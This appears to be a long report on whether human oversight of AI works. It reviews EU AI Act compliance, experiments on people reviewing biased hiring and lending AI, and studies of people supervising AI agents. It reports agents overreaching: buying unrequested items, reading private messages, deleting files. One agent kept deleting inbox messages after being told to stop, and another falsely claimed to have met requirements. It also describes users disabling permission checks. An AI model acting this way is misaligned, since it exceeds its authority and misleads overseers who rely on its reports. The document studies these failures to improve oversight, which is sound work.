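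The auditors called these cases potential violations, and the department might have been able to explain some of them, but the difference is large enough to suggest that its checks missed many violations. Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law in particular, because a candidate who gets a rejection email seldom knows that software ranked her. If the employer broke the law by not posting the notice, she has little chance of finding out, and so lacks the evidence she would need to complain.

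### From compliance to outcomes

Organisations preparing for the AI Act could easily repeat this pattern. A practitioner writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about Article 26(2) tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. The chart identifies the overseer but doesn't show that she has any training, or that anyone would listen to her if she stopped the system.

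A better file would contain the caseworker's training record, a written statement of her authority and figures on her workload. An inspector could then compare the file with the system's logs. If the logs showed that she approved ninety refusals in forty minutes, that would be strong evidence that her oversight was nominal, even if she had been trained.

Paperwork checks are much worse at showing that oversight works than at showing that it fails. Imagine two benefit offices with identical job descriptions, training courses and average reviewing times. Each plants 60 errors in its files as a test. Caseworkers at the first office catch 45, and those at the second catch 12. An inspector who read only the paperwork would rate both offices the same. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* raises this difficulty.

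Even the seeded errors would not show whether the law had made a difference, since the first office may have been just as careful before. Measuring that requires comparing how many tenants each office wrongly refused before and after the duties applied, ideally alongside figures from similar offices that the law didn't cover. The postponement to December 2027 gives regulators more than a year to collect the "before" figures. Without them, regulators will struggle to find out whether fewer people lost their homes, even if they can count the offices that appointed an overseer.

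## Experiments on people reviewing AI recommendations

Before-and-after figures from a benefit office would leave some doubt about what caused any improvement, because rents, staff and software all change over a year. Experimenters can remove much of that doubt by randomly assigning people to work with one AI system, another, or none. In the experiments below, the AI advises and a person decides, as when the caseworker receives a draft refusal. Green's first objection to oversight policies rests largely on such research.

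### Hiring and lending with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). To recruit real applicants, the researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to do two tasks. In one, participants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they each received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to give back to the lender. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant had performed.

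They then trained two kinds of AI to predict this performance. The "fair" AI used an applicant's age, education, income and score on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced measured accuracy from about 92% to 85% in the lending task. The researchers had no separate test set, so both figures may be too high.

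Finally, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries each made twelve choices between two applicants. The HR staff chose whom to hire to do sums, and the bankers chose whom to lend money to. A third worked without AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic it considered relevant. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people with the fair AI that it avoided this. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

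The professionals followed both AIs at the same low rate. Even when the two applicants' overall grades were furthest apart, the professionals chose the one with the higher grade only about 55% of the time. Bankers working alone got back an average of 109 points for every 100 they lent, about what they would have got by picking at random. With the generic AI they got back 110, but would have got 120 by always following it. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, calls this reluctance to take advice from a machine algorithm aversion, and contrasts it with automation bias.

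Reviewers ignored most of the AI's advice, but this didn't protect applicants from discrimination. Suppose a bank chooses between a man and a woman 1,000 times, and the AI always gives the man a much higher grade. Without the AI, reviewers would pick men and women equally often. If the grades lead them to pick the man 55% of the time, men get 550 loans and women 450. A reviewer who saw only a dozen of these cases wouldn't notice the difference.

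In the experiment, people working alone chose women somewhat more often than men with similar characteristics, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. This difference disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI shifted choices towards men, but it is less clear how far. The conference paper says this AI created a bias against women, while one passage in the longer report says it only reduced the bias against men.

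With the generic AI, participants also chose fewer Italians. The fair AI did not remove the German participants' preference for Germans. It gave no grade for nationality, but participants could still see nationality on the screen and give it as much weight as they liked. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. That is mildly reassuring, because some researchers had feared that prejudiced people would use unbiased advice to discriminate more precisely.

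Participants had little idea of how the AI affected them. They rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them what each one did. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. An office may therefore learn little by asking its caseworkers how much they rely on the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This seems sensible, but the experiment didn't test it.

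### What the professionals said about their employers

The researchers also interviewed thirteen participants and held group discussions with them. The interviewees saw their job as representing their employer's point of view and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first.

This makes it harder to rely on an overseer's good intentions. A recruiter who thinks an AI's recommendations unfairly favor men might still follow them if she believes her manager wants to hire more men.

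The interviewees thought they were better than an AI at judging individual circumstances, and they doubted that it could assess an interview. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. There were only 13 interviewees, all volunteers, so their answers don't show how common these views are. The main results also cast some doubt on their confidence in their own judgement, since professionals working alone had chosen no better than chance. They may have been thinking of their normal work, where they know much more about an applicant than six characteristics.

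### Screening equally qualified candidates

People followed a biased AI much more closely in an American experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 528 people through the research platform Prolific to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. To make these four about equally qualified, the researchers used ChatGPT to generate eight work histories for each occupation, then picked the four that a separate group of raters had scored most alike. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, which helped to hide the study's purpose and to catch people who weren't paying attention.

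The researchers, rather than an AI, chose which candidates to mark as recommended, so they could control the bias exactly. For the "moderate" bias, they copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred White candidates, or reversed those rates. For the "severe" bias, they recommended only White candidates or only candidates from the other group. Every participant did a first round without advice, and then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order.

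Participants had to choose three people, so they always favoured one group by two to one unless they picked the unqualified candidate. The researchers dropped the rounds in which that happened. The results for high-status jobs were as follows.

| Advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
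| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

With moderate bias, participants' choices matched the AI's advice almost exactly. With severe bias, they differed from it by 9 or 10 percentage points, and by about 14 or 15 for low-status jobs. Participants may have noticed that the AI was recommending only one group and pushed back a little, but the gap isn't good evidence of this, because when the advice is at 0% or 100%, any careless mistake also moves the result towards the middle. Even reviewers who react to severe bias would miss moderate bias, which is closer to what the researchers found in real models.

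Thinking the AI's recommendations were poor did not reliably stop people from being influenced by them. When the recommendations were severely biased against White candidates, people who called them poor were still about 45% less likely to prefer White candidates for high-status jobs than with no advice. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

One likely reason these participants followed the AI so much more closely than the European professionals did is that their candidates were equally good. When nothing else separates the candidates, a recommendation can decide the choice, and a participant who accepts it has made no mistake about any individual candidate, so the harm appears only across many choices. The Americans also received a flat payment, while the Europeans had stated their own preferences before they began and earned more if they chose well.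 The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered.

The comparison suggests that the benefit office's borderline claims need the most attention. A caseworker may well reject a draft that contradicts a payslip. But when the rules could support either decision, she can follow the agent every time without making an obvious error, even if the agent consistently favours one group of tenants.

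### A better AI and a less attentive recruiter

Some earlier experiments measured accuracy instead of discrimination. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and pick out the candidates with good mathematical ability. He built the CVs from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. The others had an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or almost always, and he told them how accurate it was.

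Recruiters with no AI spent about 20 seconds on each CV. Those with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds longer, while those with the 85% AI spent no more time than people working alone. So the recruiters checked less when they had the better of the two imperfect AIs, as Bainbridge would have expected.

Dell'Acqua also concluded that the worse AI led to better decisions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Recruiters working alone were right 72.3% of the time. The 85% accurate AI raised this by about 2 percentage points and the 75% accurate AI by about 3, and the gap between the two could easily be due to chance. The worse AI had a clearer advantage only on a scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, and that result was borderline.

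His figures also suggest that inattention wasn't the only problem, because the recruiters kept overriding the AI while checking too little to do it well. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85%-accurate AI without reading a single CV would have been right 85% of the time. The real recruiters followed it about 74% of the time and were right about 74% of the time. For every 100 CVs, they must therefore have rejected roughly 18 correct recommendations and only 8 wrong ones.

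Later evidence suggests that an office should ask whether the reviewer adds anything, rather than buy a worse AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

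### When people can adjust the answer

The option to change an algorithm's output can make people more willing to use it without making the result more accurate. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this in 2021 with 292 students at ETH Zurich, and summarise the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, which the researchers had matched so that the two estimates were almost identical.

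When students had to accept the model's estimate as it was, 66% chose to use the model. When they could adjust the estimate, this share rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They also adjusted badly wrong estimates less often than nearly right ones, and by smaller amounts. An overseer whose main job is to catch serious errors needs to adjust badly wrong estimates more often, and by larger amounts.

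The Joint Research Centre's experiment has since found a similar loss among working professionals, who would have earned more by accepting the advice. Some people should still be able to override an AI, since child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores. The students had little basis for correcting the model because, much like the model, they had only a short profile. A caseworker who can phone an employer about a payslip has information that the agent lacks.

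### Judging before seeing the advice

One popular remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases, and varied whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging.

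Asking people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's may also make them more attached to their own mistakes. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional finding first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

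Suppose, for illustration, that an agent drafts 100 decisions and 90 are right. If judging first leads a caseworker to reject an additional 30% of the wrong drafts, she corrects three errors. But if it also leads her to reject an additional 5% of the right ones, she spoils four or five good decisions, and the office ends up worse off. When an agent is right 90% of the time, judging first reduces errors only if it raises the rejection rate for wrong drafts by more than nine times as much as it raises the rate for right ones.

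So the remedy suits tasks where the reviewer's own answer is reliable. That probably includes adding up a tenant's regular income from payslips, but it excludes guessing from six characteristics who will repay a loan. The office could also take a second look when the caseworker and the agent disagree, instead of automatically accepting the caseworker's first answer.

### Making reviewers accountable

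Psychologists studied how accountability affects people's use of automated aids long before current AI systems existed. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-related errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in an earlier experiment by the same group, telling airline pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect. The pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Professionals may have such strong habits that one more instruction adds little, or the pilot study may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

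The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to account for. A caseworker can be judged by whether her decision was right (outcome accountability) or by how she reached it (process accountability). In a 1999 review of research on judgement in general, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain their process to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. People who know what the audience wants tend to give it that answer.

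In the two hiring experiments that paid people more for better choices, both the European professionals and Dell'Acqua's recruiters still rejected a lot of good advice. Neither experiment had a group without this incentive, so people might have done even worse without it. The benefit office can also ask a process question, such as "How did you work out this tenant's regular income?", soon after the decision, while it may take months to find out whether the decision was right.

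### Explanations, training and warnings

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding an explanation to the AI's advice made no significant difference to how well the person and the AI did together, even though an explanation ought to help a reviewer tell good advice from bad. Wilson and colleagues, reviewing other studies, note that some found less over-reliance with explanations, that the type of explanation often matters, and that explanations seem more valuable when the task is difficult. An explanation is most likely to help when the reviewer can check it quickly. A caseworker can look up "Income of £2,100, of which £700 is holiday pay", but has nothing to look up when the explanation is a plus sign next to "education", which is roughly what the European professionals saw.

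Wilson and colleagues had half of their participants take an implicit-association test before screening the CVs and the other half take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, which here represented racial groups and high or low status. Employers sometimes use it to make staff aware of unconscious bias, so taking it before screening was similar to workplace bias training. Taking the test first increased the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job by about 13 percentage points.

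That is a large effect if it is real, but none of the direct comparisons behind it was statistically significant. The researchers did find that the order of the tasks changed how participants treated high-status jobs compared with low-status ones. That finding concerns people's own stereotypes and doesn't show that the test made them less likely to follow a biased AI. Participants screened the CVs within minutes of taking the test, so the experiment can't show whether any effect would last until the following week.

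The European professionals with the generic AI had a plain warning that it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair one. The warning clearly wasn't enough, though the experiment can't measure how much it helped because no group used the generic AI without a warning. This matters because organisations might be tempted to rely on warnings, which are cheap.

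Dell'Acqua's recruiters did respond to information about accuracy. They followed the 75% accurate AI about 53% of the time, 21 percentage points less than the 85% accurate one. They had also practised with the AI and received feedback on their answers, so the stated percentage was only part of what they knew. Recruiters with the 85% AI knew that about one recommendation in seven was wrong, but they spent no longer on each CV than people with no AI. A reviewer can't tell from a general warning which cases to check, but she can use the benefit office's rule on unusual pay to identify particular claims.

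### One reviewer, one session

These experiments are good at showing what changes one person's decisions. Because the European professionals were randomly assigned an AI, the differences between the groups are unlikely to be due to the generic AI's users being more sexist to begin with. The experimenters could also compare choices with outcomes they already knew, such as how many sums an applicant had done, whereas a real employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed.

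But the participants did the job for an hour or less. A caseworker who has seen 5,000 drafts may have learned where the agent goes wrong, or may have stopped reading them. Errors were also far more common in some experiments than they would be in a well-tested system. Dell'Acqua's better AI was wrong 15% of the time, and a reviewer who encounters one error in 200 files would have much less reason to stay alert. Researchers also often exclude people who fail attention checks, whereas an employer's inattentive reviewers keep deciding cases.

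The stakes were also small. The European professionals earned about €4 to €6, and their decisions could not leave anyone homeless or get them sued. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well people review AI recommendations, since people may try harder when a family's housing depends on them. But they may also overestimate it, because no manager was pressing the participants to work faster or stop overriding the AI.

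Participants also worked alone and couldn't change the AI. A professional who realised that the generic AI favoured men could reject a recommendation, but she couldn't ask a colleague whether he had noticed it too or get anyone to withdraw the system. In a bank, reporting the bias once might prevent more discrimination than a year of individual overrides.

An organisation could overcome some of these limits by experimenting on its own work. For six months, the benefit office could randomly choose whether caseworkers see the agent's draft before or after they enter their own income figure. Auditors who didn't know which order the caseworker had used would recheck a random sample of files from each group and correct any errors. The office would learn whether judging first still helps experienced staff with real claims, and whether it helps less as they get used to the routine.

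## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

In the hiring and lending experiments, nothing happened until a person made a choice. An AI agent keeps working unless someone stops it, so its overseer has to notice a wrong action and step in before the action does harm. The overseer may also have to follow dozens of steps, while the recruiters had one recommendation to accept or reject. Researchers have begun to test how well people do this with agents that run errands, write code, look things up and shop online.

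### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people, none of whom worked in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, errands and preparations for a flight. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were needed to carry out the user's requests. The other seven went beyond the requests, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, to read the user's private messages and to permanently delete an old timesheet.

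One group allowed or denied every action. Another had an AI reviewer that had judged each action before the study. It let eight actions through and referred ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five of the requested actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

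| Design | People | Share of overreach stopped | Average number of decisions during the day | Average time, including setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst, although Baum and colleagues' case for exercising oversight in advance might suggest they would do best. After adjusting for the order of the actions and the differences between them, Yan found that the rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. The gap with automated review was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

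The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules people set were "ask", which only puts the decision off until the assistant tries to act. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, the user had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is harder to explain why these people approved so much. They said yes to 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on every action. The comparison is a little unfair, because "never" rules had already removed some likely refusals from the count. But even with the automatic outcomes included, 60% of overreach went ahead under the rules. The number of questions doesn't explain the difference either, since the automated-review group answered about as many. Perhaps people who had just set four rules felt they had already dealt with safety, but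 the experiment can't test this.

The rules group also wasn't fully randomized, because 19 of its 35 members joined later, when Yan was recruiting for that group alone. Among randomly assigned participants, the gap between rules and per-action approval was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had rules.

### What per-action approval achieved

People asked to approve each action refused about 60% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94% of those the user had asked for. That is better than one would expect from the usual complaints about rubber-stamping, since someone who tapped "allow" out of habit would have let both kinds through at the same rate.

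The 60% figure may understate how well participants did. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group refused about two thirds of the overreaching actions. People may want an action that goes beyond their request, so someone who approves $12 of travel insurance because it seems like a good idea hasn't missed an error.

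On the other hand, the participants had only 18 decisions to make, at about eight seconds each, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Turan's model of reviewer fatigue would predict little trouble in so short a session. Suppose a better agent oversteps once in 500 actions. At the same pace, reviewing them all would take its user over an hour, and she would have a 60% chance of stopping the one overreach if her attention didn't decline.

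An automated reviewer is meant to solve this problem, and in Yan's study it flagged every case of overreach. People then approved 46% of those cases. Refusing everything the reviewer flagged would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked three actions people had asked for, including the ride to the airport. The approval requests described each action in the same neutral words in all three designs. Telling people why the reviewer flagged an action might have helped, though Yan didn't try this.

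Participants felt about equally in control whichever design they had, so an organisation can't choose between permission systems by asking users which makes them feel safe. Yan suggests showing people what an "ask" rule will mean in practice and offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one known person but asking about new recipients. Unlike an "ask" rule, the benefit office's software block on contacting a landlord without consent settles the matter in advance. But firm rules also have a drawback, since "never" rules in the experiment blocked 11 actions that the user had requested.

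### Programmers and hidden faults

Code can be hard to judge because a program can run without errors and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and made an obvious error that failed the automatic tests in another two. In the remaining two, its code passed the tests but contained a hidden fault, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

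One program had to add up each member's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

The tasks came in two rounds of three. In the first round, participants fixed the hidden fault in 10 of 36 cases (27.8%). The researchers then showed them how their programs had performed, and in the second round they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51.4%). They didn't make extra checks more often in the second round, but they understood the results better. Among people whose checks exposed the fault, 11 of 15 recognised it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

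The feedback may have caused this improvement, and one participant said that an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. But everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of feedback and practice. The success rates also depend heavily on the choice of faults. Only 8% of participants fixed the hardest one, while 75% fixed the missing refunds.

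Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of working with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many faults they fixed.

### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish three easily confused kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did to check it, such as reading the code, running it with their own examples or questioning the agent. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the fault. An experiment can count how often they did, but this is a narrower test than whether oversight lowers risk across a whole organisation.

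People's confidence in their work was a poor guide to whether it was right. They missed 43 hidden faults, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were barely more confident when they had fixed the fault. Their ratings of how thorough they had been were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who caught one hidden fault and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on average, on the one they caught. A team leader might therefore learn something by asking a caseworker which files she checked less carefully than usual, but would learn little by comparing ratings between caseworkers.

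Visible activity was also a poor guide. Participants worked on a hidden fault 71 times, and the table shows how far their checking got.

| What the participant did | Number of tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something that the task's requirements put at risk | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
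| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, for a total of 28. An auditor checking the logs would have found signs of review in 92% of tasks, but participants fixed the fault in only 39%. In 23 tasks the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't realize what it meant.

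This is why an activity log can't prove that a review took place, although it can show that one was impossibly quick. The log may record that a caseworker opened the payslip, but she may have looked at the total and missed the holiday pay.

Good reviewers can also look idle in logs. People who fixed a hidden fault spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, probably because they were reading and thinking. They also took almost twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so a long review isn't proof of a careful one. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably predicted who would find the fault.

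A better record would contain the result of a relevant check, such as the income figure the caseworker enters before seeing the agent's draft. A wrong figure would show that she had overlooked something.

### The effect of a visible failure

An obvious mistake seems to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

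The 9% success rate also calls for caution because it is far lower than we would expect if the visible failure had made people alert and the effect had then worn off. In that case, their success rate should have returned to roughly 39%, the share of hidden faults that participants fixed when the fault came before the visible failure. A correct answer may be especially reassuring just after a wrong one, or those six people might have missed the faults anyway. Across all tasks, participants did about as well before a visible failure as after one.

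If planting an obvious error keeps reviewers alert for only one task, an organisation would have to plant each one just before a real error, and it can't predict when real errors will come.

### Displaying what the agent did

People who use an agent often get a running record of its plan, steps and reasons, which is supposed to help them catch mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research that tested whether it does. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps screenshots.

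The researchers began by watching people use the existing display with three tasks running at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct saving. In another task, the participant believed a log entry that listed three items as added to a food order, although the agent had added only two.

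Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet. The checklist also listed assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family didn't live in the state. People caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. People's explanations are more revealing than these percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had gone about the job in a reasonable way. A flowchart makes the overall approach easy to see but can hide the step that went wrong.

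The last study compared the ordinary display with one that built the checklist into the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary display to 77% with the checklist, a gain of only two correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The improvement came entirely from people wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers when they had the checklist.

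With the new display, people took about 230 seconds instead of 271 when they caught an error. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence in it was higher, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, both estimates are rough, and the time difference could be due to chance.

The checklist probably encouraged this false confidence because it relied on the agent's own account, showing a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had prepared the ticks and highlights by hand, and software that generated them would add mistakes. A tick would be more reliable if it came from a separate source, like the program that recalculates tenants' incomes from their payslips.

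### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites use "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. A person overseeing an agent on such a site has to guard against the site's tricks as well as the agent's mistakes. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks by themselves. For the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, and could pause it, let it continue or abandon the task.

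Tang and colleagues' table of results shows that people who supervised the agent avoided the trick more often in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Tang and colleagues write, however, that supervision helped in 14 tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the person. When the researchers ran Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped for its user's input on the other five, where the overseer's judgement mattered most.

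| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected option | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On average, people avoided these five tricks 33% of the time when acting alone and 54% of the time when overseeing an agent. This is a real gain, although each percentage comes from only about a dozen people. But nearly half of the manipulation attempts still succeeded under oversight, in the situations where the agent most needed help.

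People often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they abandoned the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Giving up kept them safe in an experiment, where they had nothing to lose, but it is less useful to someone who has to submit a benefit claim by a deadline.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A caseworker who reads only the documents that her agent cites could easily miss information in the same way. Thirteen of the 22 participants also had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the screen showed its actions without clear reasons.

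### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent gradually makes a person worse at overseeing it. Developers can't test an agent on every sequence of actions before release, so someone has to watch it work, usually a user who also has a job to finish. She must follow the agent's plan, judge each request for approval and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. After enough requests, she starts approving them without much thought. Meanwhile, her skill at the underlying work fades, as Bainbridge warned, and a beginner may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could compound, because developers commonly use people's feedback to train the next system.

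They want developers and deployers to give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. Developers should add pauses ("points of friction") at important moments and design screens that help people keep track of what the agent is doing or catch up after losing track. Deployers should train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them between duties and help them maintain their skill at the underlying work.

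The experiments fit this argument's claim about overload quite well. Microsoft's participants struggled with long records, and people overseeing Operator had to divide their attention between the agent's plan and its actions. The experiments give less support to the idea that approval soon becomes automatic, since the people in Yan's study who approved every action could still tell requested actions from overreach at the end of a two-minute "day". Records of how people approve actions in real products over months are a better test of that idea.

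None of these experiments could show skills fading. If anything, the programmers got better during their session, and those who often delegated work to agents did no worse than the others. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said that relying on AI was making their coding skills rusty, but people aren't always good judges of this. The worry is still reasonable, because advanced programmers fixed over three times the share of hidden faults that beginners did, and an advanced programmer whose skills declined over years of delegating would presumably miss more.

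Losing a skill, such as long division, seems harmless only where something else can do the checking. A benefit office can use a simple program to check an agent's arithmetic, but it still needs someone who knows that December pay is often unusual.

The remedies had mixed results. Approving every action involved the most friction of Yan's three designs and stopped the most overreach, but it took about 13 seconds longer than the rules. A pause helps only if people use it to look at the right thing. Nearly all the programmers stopped to make an extra check, but most of them still missed the fault. Microsoft's redesigned screen was a sensible attempt to help people follow what an agent had done, but it left them more confident in the agent's mistakes. This doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, who never claimed that any redesign would do. Still, a developer should test a new screen on wrong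 answers before relying on it. These experiments didn't test rotation, training or regular practice without the agent.

### Frequent mistakes and obedient agents

As in some of the hiring experiments, errors were far more common and the stakes far lower than they would be at work. The coding agent, for example, got four of the six tasks wrong, and one programmer admitted checking less because the tasks felt unimportant.

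The agents in these experiments were also unusually easy to stop. A refusal always worked, because they followed a script, played from a recording or had already finished. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though she had told it to ask before acting, and carried on when she told it to stop. Being more vigilant would not have made her an effective overseer if the stop command did nothing.

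Almost all participants also worked alone, with one agent, for no more than an hour or two. No second programmer reviewed the code that ignored refunds, and no auditor compared several users' results and noticed that they had all missed the same fault.

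## Oversight observed in working organisations

Records of ordinary work can cover months rather than an hour or two, and the people in them have real deadlines and something to lose. But while observers can usually count how often an overseer objected, they can seldom tell how often she should have.

### Approving an agent's actions at work

Some of the largest published records come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. For a long time, the agent asked permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of these requests. The same users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent submitted for approval.

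Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex, which is plausible, but it also says that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful person would approve too. The difference between requests and plans is more informative, though it has several possible explanations. A plan is easier to read than a command, and changing direction is easier before the work has started. A user may also reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, without having found a mistake.

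Many users had chosen to be asked for permission less often. According to Anthropic, 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking. Some of these rules were broader than they looked. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program also lets it delete files or send data to a stranger.

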